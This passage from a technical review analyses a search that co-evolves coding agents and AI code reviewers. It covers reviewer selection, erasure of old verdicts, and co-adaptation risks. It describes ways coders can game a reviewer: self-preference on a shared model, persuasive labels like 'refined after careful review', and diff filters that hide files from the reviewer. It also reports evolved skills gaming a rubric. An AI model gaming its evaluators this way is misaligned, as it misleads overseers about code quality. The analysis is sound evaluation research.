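A merge doesn't prove that code is good, either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged agent pull requests for 30 days, looking for later fixes in the same project that edited at least one of the same files. They used a language model, checked against human annotators, to identify which of these fixes repaired the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged pull requests, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix and 4.5 percent had a confirmed one. In a comparison within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

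The true share of faulty merges is probably higher than 4.5 percent, because the method misses faults that nobody fixed within a month or that developers repaired without opening a pull request. Still, this evidence suggests that "accept" labels are more reliable than "reject" labels.

Running merged performance fixes reveals more problems. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance problems that agents had tried to fix. They reran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

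Among rejected fixes, only 6 of the 23 claims that Qi and colleagues could rerun held up, so maintainers' decisions seem to partly reflect quality. The comparison with merged fixes is rough because the rejected fixes all came with a measurement, while the merged ones all changed a test. The reruns for rejected fixes were also only a small pilot.

Much of what predicted a merge was outside the patch. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37 percent to 70 percent, and with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had merged, from 33 to 84 percent. Qi and colleagues found no such difference in the fixes' coded content, tests or measurements, but deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26 percent) than in rejected ones (15 percent). If these pull requests were used as the reference, a reviewer that favors deletions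 could score higher even if deletions don't improve a fix.

Many pull requests are merged without a documented review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The merged code may also differ from the code the agent submitted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8 percent of them, but 45.1 percent of the merged ones were revised first, most often to fix bugs. Pull requests that the same developers made without the agent needed revision almost as often (41.5 percent).

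Peralta and colleagues give a much lower figure, 15.4 percent, because they counted only merges in which a reviewer visibly gave feedback or added commits. In one of these merges, a reviewer corrected the agent's patch and merged it without further work by the agent. If the reference labeled the agent's original patch "accept", an AI reviewer would lose points for noticing what the human reviewer had to correct.

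### Asking people again

Anchor builders could ask people to judge old patches afresh instead of relying on whether they were accepted or rejected. DoorDash did something similar when it built DashBench, a benchmark for its own AI code reviewer. It asked engineers to annotate possible problems in past pull requests they had written, then compared their annotations with the original findings and with a language-model judge's assessments.

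DoorDash calls the human feedback "frequently wrong". The engineers missed real problems, accepted weak complaints, and interpreted the context of old pull requests inconsistently. When the three sources disagreed, DoorDash rechecked the evidence by hand and used the resolved cases to calibrate the judge.

This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no error rate. It also concerns individual review comments. A maintainer can overlook a minor problem and still be right to merge the patch, so errors in comments don't necessarily mean as many errors in verdicts. But METR's maintainers were also inconsistent when they judged whole patches, so a single person's verdict on a patch is a weak reference too.

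### When the anchor differs from the patches under review

A reviewer can also do well on an accurately labeled anchor but badly on the patches it is supposed to judge. One difference between the two sets is the base rate, the share of patches that are good. Half the patches in each anchor are good. Nakashima and colleagues report that projects in AIDev accepted between 55 percent (GitHub Copilot) and 86 percent (OpenAI Codex) of agents' pull requests, and 83 percent of people's. Of the verdicts from the DeepSWE search that Iacob and colleagues break down by test result, about 81 percent were on patches that passed.

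If a reviewer accepts 80 percent of good patches and 40 percent of bad ones, then out of 50 good and 50 bad patches it rejects 10 good and 30 bad, so three quarters of its rejections are right. Out of 81 good and 19 bad patches, the same reviewer rejects about 16 good and 11 bad, so most of its rejections are wrong because there are more good patches for it to reject by mistake.

The base rate also affects which rules are best. A rule such as "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass" makes more sense when four patches in five are good than when only half are. A search that compares reviewers on a balanced anchor gives equal weight to errors on good and bad patches, and may choose a reviewer that is too strict for the patches it will review. Balancing is still useful, since without it a reviewer that accepted every Codex pull request would be right 86 percent of the time.

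CRAVE dates from 2025, and people probably wrote most of its pull requests, whereas the reviewer in the search judges patches written by a coding agent. Watanabe and colleagues found that, among merged pull requests, 39.9 percent of those made with Claude Code combined several purposes, against 12.2 percent of the human ones. Those made with Claude Code were also more likely to add or change tests (18.8 percent against 4.5) and to restructure existing code (24.9 against 14.9). A rule that works on a small human bug fix may be less reliable on a patch that fixes a bug, rewrites the surrounding code and adds tests.

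The DeepSWE anchor more closely matches the search it is used for in this respect, since models wrote all its patches and its tasks come from the same benchmark. But the coder in that search runs on GPT-6 Astra, which wrote none of the anchor's patches. The search also keeps changing the coder, so the coder's mistakes may gradually become less like the ones in the anchor.

The reviewer's underlying model may also have been trained on public pull requests and memorized their outcomes. Even if it hasn't memorized an outcome, it might recognize accepted code, because merged code stays in the project and appears in later copies, while rejected code usually doesn't. A reviewer that favors familiar code could then score well on old pull requests without being equally good at judging new ones.

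The reviewer model may have seen CRAVE's pull requests in its training data. Nobody has shown that this affects CRAVE, but OpenAI's finding that models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified makes it plausible, and Iacob and colleagues report no check for it. Keeping training, validation and test rows apart doesn't help if the model saw all three before the search began. A simple check would be to compare the reviewer's accuracy on pull requests from before and after the model's training cutoff. The DeepSWE pairs carry less of this risk because they come from recent attempts and no project merged either patch.

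### What better labels would record

Recording the reason for each rejection would be the most useful addition. Anchor builders could then leave out duplicates and abandoned experiments, and score bugs separately from poor design. For rejections with no recorded reason, Nakashima and colleagues suggest simple filters. These include removing pull requests closed within seven days by the person who opened them, and those closed within 45 days by someone who never commented. The filters are only moderately accurate (the first has an average precision and recall of about 69 percent), so they would keep some unexplained rejections and remove some useful ones.

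Each row should contain the exact version of the patch that the maintainer judged, with the test result and the maintainer's decision in separate fields. Researchers could then score reviewers separately on patches that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected because of the code. Where several people judged a patch, the row should keep all their verdicts, because a reviewer's mistake means less when two of three people would merge the patch than when everyone rejected it.

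Labels should also take later events into account. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes bugs from SWE-bench, finds the earlier pull request that introduced each one, and uses the bug report to write the comment that a good reviewer should have made. For the username bug, that pull request would be the one that first used `$` in the pattern. A label based on the outcome would be "accept", because the project merged the change despite its fault. DoorDash likewise includes pull requests that its engineers later reverted or urgently repaired, along with harmless ones to test for false alarms.

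Another approach is to turn a reviewer's objection into something a program can check. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) pairs each of 234 human review comments, taken from 184 pull requests, with at least one test of whether a patch addresses the comment. Some tests run the code, and others inspect its text, so they can check requests about how the code is organized. Unlike human reviewers, the tests give the same result every time, but they could reject a good solution that the commenter hadn't thought of.

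Finally, each row should record when the patch was written and which person or model wrote it. Readers need the dates to check for patches that the model saw in training, and the authorship to tell whether the reviewer does worse on agents' patches than on people's. Anchors also need regular updates as projects and coding agents change. DoorDash plans to keep adding new pull requests to DashBench and retiring stale ones. This takes a lot of work for a small dataset. DoorDash started with about 1,000 pull requests and based its published comparison on 105.

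## How the review score steers the search for better coders

The anchor's labels affect coders only indirectly. They determine which reviewer judges patches, and that reviewer's verdicts influence which coding agents the search develops further. The Red Queen Gödel Machine selects both reviewers and coding agents in a single search.

### A workspace with three agents

The search keeps every version it produces in an archive structured as a tree. Each version, or node, is a folder of code, called a workspace, that contains a coder, a reviewer and an editing agent (which Iacob and colleagues call the meta-agent). The tree starts with one simple workspace. To add another, the search copies an existing workspace and has its editing agent improve the copy. The copy becomes a child of the original, which can have more children.

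The editing agent may change any file in the workspace, including the prompts, the tools and its own instructions. It can't change the language model or the program that runs and scores the agents. One early edit in the Polyglot search raised the coder's limit from 16 to 40 tool calls per task and recalibrated the reviewer.

Polyglot's coding tasks are split into 10 for training, 49 for validation and 166 for the final test, and DeepSWE's into 28, 57 and 28. Before it makes an edit, the editing agent reads how the workspace's ancestors did on the training tasks, but not on the validation tasks. Reviews can therefore help coders by giving the agent information to act on from the training tasks, and by affecting which workspaces the search selects based on the validation tasks. Iacob and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately.

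### Creating and scoring versions

The search has two operations. It can create an edited child, or it can score one node on one task. In each round it first checks whether the archive is small compared with the number of evaluations so far. If *N* is that number and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of nodes, the search creates a child when

$$N^{\alpha} \ge |\mathcal{T}|.$$

In the Polyglot search, $\alpha$ was 0.6, which allows about 16 workspaces after 100 evaluations, 63 after 1,000 and 284 after the full budget of 12,288. The average number of evaluations per workspace therefore rises from about 6 to about 43, so the search explores widely at first and evaluates each workspace more thoroughly later. The search discards any edited workspace that doesn't work.

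The search then picks a node to score, whether or not it has created a child. Within that node, it picks the role with the fewest evaluations so far, then the task with the fewest evaluations within that role. Each evaluation produces a single success or failure and uses one unit of the budget, whether it took one query to a reviewer or a long coding session.

### What the utility counts

The utility introduced earlier was the share of tasks a coder solved. Here it covers everything the workspace does:

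$$U_j(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \bar{p}_r, \qquad \bar{p}_r = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r} p_{ri}.$$

*K* is the number of roles in workspace *a*, $n_r$ is the number of tasks for role *r*, and $p_{ri}$ is the probability that the workspace succeeds on task *i* of that role. The formula averages these probabilities over the tasks in each role to get $\bar{p}_r$, then averages the results over the roles. The subscript *j* identifies the reviewer currently judging patches, because the same coder can have a different utility under another reviewer.

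That reviewer, called the seated reviewer, judges patches from every coder in the archive. A workspace's own reviewer doesn't judge its coder's patches unless it is the seated reviewer. It earns points for its workspace by giving the right verdicts on the anchor.

Three results can therefore count: whether the coder's patches pass the tests, whether the seated reviewer accepts them, and whether the workspace's own reviewer agrees with the anchor's labels. With a strict seated reviewer, a coder would get two successes for the `\Z` fix to the username bug but only one for the pasted special cases.

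The same arithmetic can reward a workspace whose coder hasn't improved. The table shows an invented parent and four possible children, with 20 results of each type.

| Workspace | Tests passed | Patches accepted | Own reviewer correct | Equal thirds | Coder's two results averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12 | 14 | 10 | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Child that passes more tests | 15 | 14 | 10 | 65.0% | 61.3% |
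| Child with more acceptances | 12 | 17 | 10 | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| Child with a better reviewer | 12 | 14 | 13 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Child that passes fewer tests | 11 | 17 | 11 | 65.0% | 62.5% |

With equal weights, all four children look equally good. But only one has a coder that passes more tests than its parent's, and the last child's coder passes fewer.

The table has two columns of totals because Iacob and colleagues never list the roles that their coding searches counted. They do say that tests score the coder, the anchor scores the reviewer, and the reviewer also scores each of the coder's patches on Polyglot. They also report that utility in the Polyglot search drops when a new reviewer takes over, because the search discards the old reviewer's verdicts. This drop could happen only if those verdicts counted toward utility, so all three scores almost certainly did.

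The weights are less clear. If acceptance is a role of its own, each result counts for a third. If it is a second task for the coder, tests and acceptance count for a quarter each and the workspace's own reviewer counts for half. Improving the reviewer's result would then raise the utility twice as much as an equal improvement in the coder's test results. Under either reading, test results count for at most a third of the utility.

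### Choosing parents by their descendants

A workspace that scores well isn't necessarily a good one to build on. Its design might be hard to improve, while a mediocre workspace might have a better editing agent. Wang and colleagues therefore judge a node by its clade, which is the node together with all its descendants. The estimate pools their results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{successes in the clade of } a}{\text{successes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}.$$

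CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose one node succeeds in 7 of its own 10 evaluations, but its children succeed in only 4 of 20. Together, they give its clade 11 successes in 30, or 37 percent. Another node succeeds in only 5 of 10, but its children succeed in 16 of 20, which gives its clade 70 percent. The search would usually pick the second node to edit.

To test this idea, Wang and colleagues looked back over finished searches and compared each node's estimate with the best result that any of its descendants reached. They left the branch containing that best descendant out of the estimate so that it didn't include part of the answer. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, when they gave more weight to nodes with more evaluations, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin machine's measure, which uses a node's own score. Without the weighting, the gap was much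 smaller (0.51 against 0.41), though on Polyglot the clade estimate was clearly better with or without it.

Those searches scored agents only by tests. In the Red Queen machine, a clade's record also includes acceptances and anchor results, so a lineage can receive more edits because its reviewers are improving, even if its coders are not. This may still lead to better coders if the edits that improve reviewers also help coders, but the correlations that Wang and colleagues found don't show that it does.

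The search uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each node from the range its record makes plausible and picks the node with the highest draw. A node with few results has a wide range, so the search sometimes picks it over nodes with higher estimates and can gather more evidence about it. As the budget runs out, the search multiplies each node's result counts by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With a tenth of the budget left, each result counts as ten, which narrows the ranges and favors the nodes that already look best.

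Wang and colleagues used clade records to choose parents, but they used a node's own record to choose what to evaluate next. Iacob and colleagues used clade records for both choices.

### A cautious estimate of success

A different score, called best-belief, determines which reviewer the search uses and which agent it returns at the end. An agent with 80 successes in 100 attempts has the same success rate as one with 4 in 5, but its record is better evidence. Best-belief accounts for the difference in evidence by using a low estimate of the true success rate.

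Before any results, it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *F*. Best-belief is the 5th percentile of that distribution:

$$BB_{0.05} = I^{-1}_{0.05}(1+S,\; 1+F),$$

where $I^{-1}$ is the function that gives the percentiles of a Beta distribution. If the assumptions behind the distribution hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is higher than this value. These are the values for four imaginary reviewers:

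| Reviewer | Correct on the anchor | Best-belief |
|---|---|---|
| Seated reviewer | 66 of 100 | 0.58 |
| Challenger A | 8 of 10 | 0.53 |
| Challenger B | 5 of 5 | 0.61 |
| Challenger C | 70 of 100 | 0.62 |

Challenger A has a higher success rate than C but a much lower best-belief, because ten results leave more room for luck.

Iacob and colleagues apply best-belief to coders in two ways. The "specialist" is the coder with the highest value on one measure, and the "generalist" is the one with the highest average across all the measures in use. When the specialist's measure is test results, reviews can influence which lineages the search explores but don't directly affect which coder it picks. This partly protects the specialist from a bad reviewer, but the search may still neglect a promising lineage because the reviewer scored it low, and so miss the coder that lineage could have produced.

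### Replacing the seated reviewer

The seated reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search called an epoch. Meanwhile, the editing agents keep producing workspaces with new reviewers, which the search tests on the anchor as part of its normal evaluations. At a checkpoint at the end of the epoch, the search compares the seated reviewer with the new ones, and the reviewer with the highest best-belief on the anchor is seated for the next epoch.

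The comparison usually uses the anchor alone. It leaves out the reviewers' verdicts on the coders' patches. If it included them, a challenger could win by agreeing with the reviewer it would replace. In an experiment on academic papers, the score also included an adversarial pool of papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted.

In the example above, C would become the reviewer. Without C, B would be chosen on only five results, the minimum that the Polyglot search requires, even though a reviewer that flips a coin gets five out of five once in 32 attempts on average. The current reviewer stays if it ties with the best challenger, which avoids a change that brings no measurable gain.

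Iacob and colleagues say that a challenger takes over only if it "statistically outperforms" the seated reviewer. Their rule is weaker, because it compares two cautious estimates without testing whether the difference could be chance. In the example, C gave four more correct verdicts in 100 than the seated reviewer. If the two records are treated as independent, the same Beta distributions give only about a 73 percent probability that C is really better. Promoting C is still reasonable if the search has to choose one of them, but the promotion isn't strong evidence of improvement.

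### Why the search erases old verdicts

When a new reviewer replaces the old one, the search deletes every result that depended on the old reviewer. Each result records which reviewer influenced it, so the search can keep test results and anchor results. It then recalculates the success counts for every node and clade.

In the earlier table, the child with more acceptances had 39 successes in 60, and its parent had 36. Without the old reviewer's verdicts, the two tie at 22 in 40. The child that passes more tests and the child with a better reviewer still lead the parent, with 25 in 40 each.

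If the search kept the old verdicts, a new reviewer would have little influence for a long time. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 95 of a coder's 100 patches and the new one accepts 8 of the next 20. The combined acceptance rate would be 86 percent, even though the new reviewer accepts only 40 percent.

Iacob and colleagues tested this by running a search without erasure. They compared the ranking of the agents before and after a change of reviewer, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the order stayed the same. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above without erasure. With erasure, it settled well below 1 in all three of their domains (coding, paper writing and mathematical proofs).

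Some of that difference is unavoidable, because deleting a large share of the results at random would also change the ranking. A better control would replace the reviewer with an identical copy, erase the old verdicts anyway, and measure how much the ranking changed. However, the rankings didn't move back toward the old order as new results came in, which suggests that the new reviewers applied different standards.

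The search without erasure supports erasure as a way of giving the new reviewer influence over the ranking, but it doesn't show that the search finds better agents as a result. Its best reviewer was right on 92.9 percent of the anchor examples it judged, compared with 95.0 percent for the full method, and both figures have a margin of error of more than 10 points. The experiment was also on paper writing, not coding, and used Nemotron 3 Super, a different model from the one in the main searches.

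The search replaces erased verdicts at a node only when it returns there. It can then show the new reviewer the saved patches, so the coder needn't write them again. Waiting saves a lot of work on nodes that the search never revisits, but for a while, nodes have different mixtures of results. Two copies of the parent in the earlier table, for example, would each have 22 successes in 40 after erasure. If a lenient new reviewer then accepts 19 of 20 patches from one copy, that copy rises to 68 percent while the other stays at 55 percent, though their coders are identical. The search reduces this distortion by evaluating the least-tested role first, but only on the nodes it selects.

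Erasure also explains the sudden drops in the graphs that Iacob and colleagues publish. When a new reviewer takes over, best-belief can fall because the search has fewer results or because the new reviewer is stricter, even if the coder hasn't changed. It can rise afterwards simply because results accumulate again. Such a graph can't show whether coders are improving from one epoch to the next unless it uses a measure that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as tests.

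### Why checkpoints become less frequent

Every replacement can make earlier work obsolete, so the search can't afford to change reviewers too often. In the Polyglot search, the checkpoints came at powers of two: after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Suppose that every checkpoint brings a new reviewer and every earlier result depends on the old one. The number of results to redo over the whole search is then

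$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^Q = 2^{Q+1} - 1 < 2B,$$

where *B* is the total number of evaluations and $2^Q$ is the last checkpoint, which can't be later than *B*. If there were a checkpoint after every evaluation, the total would be $1 + 2 + \dots + B = B(B+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the budget. For the Polyglot budget of 12,288 evaluations, the difference is enormous:

| Checkpoints | Most results the search might have to redo |
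|---|---|
| After every evaluation | 75,503,616 |
| After every 100 evaluations | 750,300 |
| At powers of two | 16,383 |

The actual number is much lower because test and anchor results are kept, many nodes are never revisited, and most checkpoints keep the current reviewer. The Polyglot schedule allows 14 checkpoints, and only three of them replaced the reviewer.

Iacob and colleagues point out another benefit: later reviewers are backed by more anchor results and also stay in use longer. But the long epochs also prolong the effect of a poor choice late in the search. The last power of two below 12,288 is 8,192, so the reviewer chosen at that checkpoint judges patches for the final third of the search, even if an editing agent produces a better one after 9,000 evaluations.

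### What the guarantees cover

The mathematical guarantees start from a theorem by Wang and colleagues. They show that a search could make the same choices as the original, proof-based Gödel machine if it knew the true value of every clade, which is how good the best agent to come out of that clade would be. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that each change uses one unit of the budget, that finding proofs uses none of it, and that an agent's chance of success on a task stays the same however often the search tests it.

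A changing reviewer would violate the last assumption. Iacob and colleagues restore the assumption by keeping the reviewer fixed within each epoch and erasing its verdicts afterwards. They prove that each epoch is then a search with a fixed target, but acknowledge that the proof could fail in practice if the provider updates the model during an epoch.

Even within an epoch, this doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best coder, because the theorem requires perfect knowledge of each clade's value and the real search only estimates it from past results. The target changes between epochs, so utilities from before and after a checkpoint aren't comparable.

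Iacob and colleagues also prove that the seated reviewer's score on the anchor improves. If the search scores every candidate on the whole anchor, each replacement must score higher than the reviewer it replaces. A replaced reviewer can never return, because its score is fixed and the score needed to win rises with each replacement.

In the DeepSWE search, however, the seat changed hands 11 times among only eight reviewers, including the first. That makes 12 periods in the seat, so reviewers who had lost it must have returned four times. They could return because the search compares reviewers on incomplete records, and a reviewer's best-belief changes as more results arrive. For this case, Iacob and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that a new reviewer can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the old one if every candidate's estimate is within $\eta$ of its true score on the anchor. If estimates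 are accurate to within 5 percentage points, a replacement could therefore lower the reviewer's accuracy by up to 10 points.

The 95 percent confidence in best-belief also weakens when the search picks the highest value from many candidates. Suppose 20 reviewers are equally good, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a best-belief above its true accuracy. The chance that at least one is overrated is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent, and the search is likely to pick an overrated reviewer. Iacob and colleagues' proof for a series of selections avoids this problem by assuming the 5 percent limit still holds after selection.

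None of these results guarantees better code. A reviewer that accepts every patch gives the search a fixed target, but its verdicts contain no information about which coder is better. A reviewer that improves on the anchor may also get worse at judging the current coders' patches, since the proofs don't connect the two.

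## Shared code, shared models and co-adaptation

A coder's acceptance rate may rise because its patches improve, or only because the coder and reviewer have changed in ways that make them agree more often. The second case is co-adaptation. It could happen in the Red Queen Gödel Machine without any agent intending it, because the coder and reviewer run on the same language model and share code, one editing agent rewrites both, and the search favors coders whose patches the reviewer accepts.

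### One model on both sides

The Polyglot search uses GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort for the coder, the reviewer and the editing agent. The DeepSWE search uses GPT-6 Astra for all three, at high effort for the editing agent and low effort for the other two.

A known risk of this arrangement is self-preference, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes as a judge's tendency to favor outputs that resemble its own over those that do the task best. Iacob and colleagues cite earlier research in which this bias correlated with a model's ability to recognize its own text and persisted even when the model's own answer was worse.

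For code, tests make the bias measurable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the number of functions a judge calls correct with the number that pass their tests, separately for each model that wrote them. Suppose 50 of 100 functions pass in each of two groups. If a judge approves 60 from its own model and 52 from another, it overrates its own model by ten functions and the other by two. The comparison between groups matters because a lenient judge overrates everyone. A judge can also be inaccurate when its approvals equal the number of passing functions. If five of ten functions pass and the judge approves only the other five, the totals match but every verdict is wrong.

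A coder and reviewer built on the same model can also miss the same faults, even if the reviewer has no preference for that model's style. A model that wrongly treats `$` as matching only at the very end of a text will write the faulty username pattern, and will then approve it when it reviews the patch. The problem gets worse when the coder checks its own work carefully. Suppose a model can spot 70 of 100 faults in its own code, and the coder fixes those before submitting. The model missed the remaining 30, so a reviewer on the same model may catch hardly any of them. A different model that independently spots 70 percent of faults would catch about 21 of the 30.

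The reviewer's accuracy on the anchor doesn't measure this, because other models or people probably wrote most of the patches in it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang et al., 2026) argues that reports on language-model judges should include an estimate of how far errors depend on one another. In a coding search, that would mean comparing how often same-model and different-model reviewers miss faults in the patches the coder submitted.

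### AI tools that review each other on GitHub

Similar pairings are already common outside research systems. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents in public records from January 2024 to April 2026. AI tools reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8 percent. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 had both). Pull requests reviewed by the same product rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third, and those reviewed by a different product rose from 57 to 25,492.

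Coding products differ greatly in who reviews their pull requests. Copilot reviewed 95.7 percent of its own AI-reviewed pull requests. The figure was 54.1 percent for OpenAI Codex and 0.5 percent for Claude Code.

Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q had similar gaps, while Codex had almost none. These gaps are the opposite of what we might expect if the tools were lenient with their own work. But a minority of heavily commented pull requests produced most of the difference, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups for size, language or project. A review with many comments can also miss a serious bug.

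The study classifies products, which may share a model or run on several. It therefore shows how common the arrangement has become, but not whether the reviewers share the coders' blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing this by inserting known faults into realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that run on the same model as the coder, a related one and an independent one. This would be useful, though inserted faults may be easier to see than the ones a model makes by itself. Researchers could also include real failed patches from each model.

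### One editing agent

The editing agent can align the coder with the reviewer more directly. On Polyglot, the training results it reads can include the current reviewer's verdicts. If that reviewer keeps rejecting patches that don't add tests, the agent can tell the coder to write tests. This won't improve the patches if the tests don't check anything.

It can also give both roles the same idea in a single edit. The DeepSWE edit that created the two-call reviewer also gave the coder a new opening instruction, a checklist of what the task requires. Working from a checklist is probably good practice for both roles. But if both checklists for the username bug mention "the validator" in the singular, the coder fixes only one validator, the reviewer checks only one, and they agree on an incomplete patch.

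On DeepSWE, this pair was never used together in the search because the two-call reviewer was never seated. However, a related reviewer that was seated and had similar rules could have the same effect.

Editing agents can also work against co-adaptation. In the paper-writing search, one edit included a rule against "acceptance-seeking prose", so the editing agent had at least considered that the writer might tailor its prose to the reviewer.

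### Code that both roles use

Iacob and colleagues list 12 edits that led to the two best Polyglot coders. Six changed the reviewer's rules or how the program reads the reviewer's verdicts. Three others kept stray files, such as temporary files that a coder leaves behind, out of the diff.

A filter of this kind could improve the patch or only the reviewer's view of it. For example, a coder might fix the username pattern but leave a file called `debug_names.py` in the repository. If the filter removes the file from the patch, the project receives cleaner code. The acceptance rate could also rise with the file still there, if the filter removes it only from the diff that the reviewer reads. A filter that is too broad could also hide a file the reviewer needed to see. The short descriptions of these edits don't show which of these happened. The risk seems smaller on DeepSWE, because the official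 test program grades the same patch that the coder commits and submits.

Most edits in both searches touched such shared parts. On Polyglot, 90 percent of the accepted edits changed code or infrastructure that more than one role uses. On DeepSWE, 43 of the 52 accepted edits that changed any code (83 percent) changed shared code or both roles. An edit counts as accepted if the search kept the edited workspace, which is not evidence that the edit improved anything.

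The Polyglot figure surprised Iacob and colleagues, who take it to mean that "a single good edit tends to improve both at once". Developing two roles together would then take less than twice the work of developing one. Some edits fit this interpretation well. One fixed a bug that corrupted the record of tool calls, and others made the program retry when it couldn't parse an answer. Such fixes can help any role that relies on the same code.

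These percentages show only where edits were made, so they would be the same if shared edits mostly made the coder and reviewer agree. They also depend on the layout of the starting workspace. In the Polyglot search, every role began as one model call built from a common template, with no code of its own, so an edit to the agents' code could hardly avoid shared parts at first. The DeepSWE count includes edits that changed the coder's and the reviewer's separate instructions together, which could be two unrelated changes combined in one edit.

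To separate the two readings, one would have to compare each workspace with its parent before and after a shared edit:

| Measurement | Edit improves both roles | Edit only raises agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's success on hidden tests | rises | stays the same |
| Own reviewer's accuracy on labeled patches | rises | stays the same |
| Seated reviewer's acceptance of the coder's patches | probably rises | rises |
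| Acceptance by a reviewer on another model | probably rises | stays the same |
| Acceptance of the parent's old patches after the child's code prepares the diff | stays the same | rises if the edit changed only the presentation |

The acceptance rate, in the third row, doesn't distinguish between the readings. The first two rows need no new experiments, because the search already records test results and anchor results for each workspace. Iacob and colleagues could report how often both results rose after shared edits and after edits to one role. Individual workspaces have too few results for a reliable comparison, but pooling dozens of edits might provide enough. The last row would need some reruns, which would take little compute because they use saved patches and the coder doesn't have to write new ones.

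### Selection for acceptance

The search could still produce co-adaptation even if the coder and reviewer had different models, different editors and no shared code. It develops coders that score well, some because their patches are better and others because their patches have some feature this reviewer favors.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the acceptance rates of different coders vary for two independent reasons, the quality of their patches, with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, and their appeal to the reviewer, with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of a coder's lead over the average that we should expect to come from quality is

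$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 4 percentage points for quality and 3 for appeal, the share of a coder's lead that comes from quality is 16/25. If a coder's acceptance rate is 10 points above average, about 6.4 of those points come from better patches. If the search has removed the weak coders and the standard deviation of quality is only 1 point, the share drops to 1/10, and only about 1 point of the same lead comes from better patches. A second score would be most welcome at this stage, because the coders' test results also differ very little by then.

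Superficial features can sway a reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests language models as judges of code by changing one feature of the presentation at a time, such as its length, a claim about where the code came from, or a suggestion that it is a refined version. In some settings, the effects were large enough to change which model ranked higher. A coder that describes every patch as "refined after careful review" in a comment could therefore get more patches accepted. The search would keep that coder for its score, and its descendants would inherit the behavior.

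However, selection requires verdicts that vary. Most of the reviewers used on DeepSWE accepted nearly every patch, so their verdicts gave the search little basis for favoring any coder, whether for the quality of its patches or for their appeal to reviewers.

### What the safeguards leave open

The editing agent can't change the scoring program, so it can't make a rejection count as an acceptance or skip the hidden tests. But it controls the coder's instructions and, at least on Polyglot, some of the code that handles diffs, and both affect the verdict before the scoring program records it.

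Freezing the seated reviewer during an epoch prevents it from adapting to the coders, but the coders can still adapt to it, and a fixed reviewer is easier to learn. Replacing the reviewer stops this only if the new one has different weaknesses. A successor from the same family of workspaces, running on the same model, may well have inherited the old reviewer's weaknesses.

The anchor addresses the opposite danger, that a challenger could win the seat just by being easy on the coders. A challenger gets no credit on the anchor for agreeing with them. It can still do well on the anchor and badly on the coders' patches. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested judges against people's preferences in three coding settings and similarly found that performance on established judge benchmarks transferred only weakly.

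In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds a metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw, while developing an agent's skills against that metric. Ten reference items anchor the metric to known answers, and a separate held-out set is used to audit it. The metric collapsed and no longer detected anything meaningful when they removed the anchor safeguards, but it did not collapse when they removed the rules for adding and retiring detectors.

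In report writing, the evolved skills also ended up gaming the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and one detector fixed it. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 percent of the pairs it could decide. This is good evidence that gaming can occur in such a system and that an outside judge can expose it. In a coding search, hidden tests partly fill the outside judge's role. They catch broken code that the reviewer rates highly, but they miss highly rated code that works and is badly written.

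Finally, the editing agent never sees validation results, so it can't tailor instructions to the answers to particular validation tasks. It can still learn from the training tasks what the reviewer scores highly, and selection can adapt the population to the validation tasks even though no agent reads their results.

Other systems keep the two sides further apart. *SkillRubric* (2026) also develops an agent's guidance together with the rubric that judges it, but changes them at different times. The current rubric stays fixed while the system proposes new guidance, so a proposed rubric can't approve guidance from the same proposal. After choosing the guidance, the system trains for another ten steps before testing the new rubric, which gives the agent's behavior time to change. *VST* (2026), which looks for trading signals, has separate skill libraries for the part that predicts results and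 the parts that evaluate them. The evaluators see the actual results but never the prediction.

The Red Queen machine could borrow from both, for example by forbidding edits that change coder and reviewer together. It would then lose some of the savings that Iacob and colleagues see in shared edits, and it would have to make the repair to the tool-call record twice.

### What happened in paper writing

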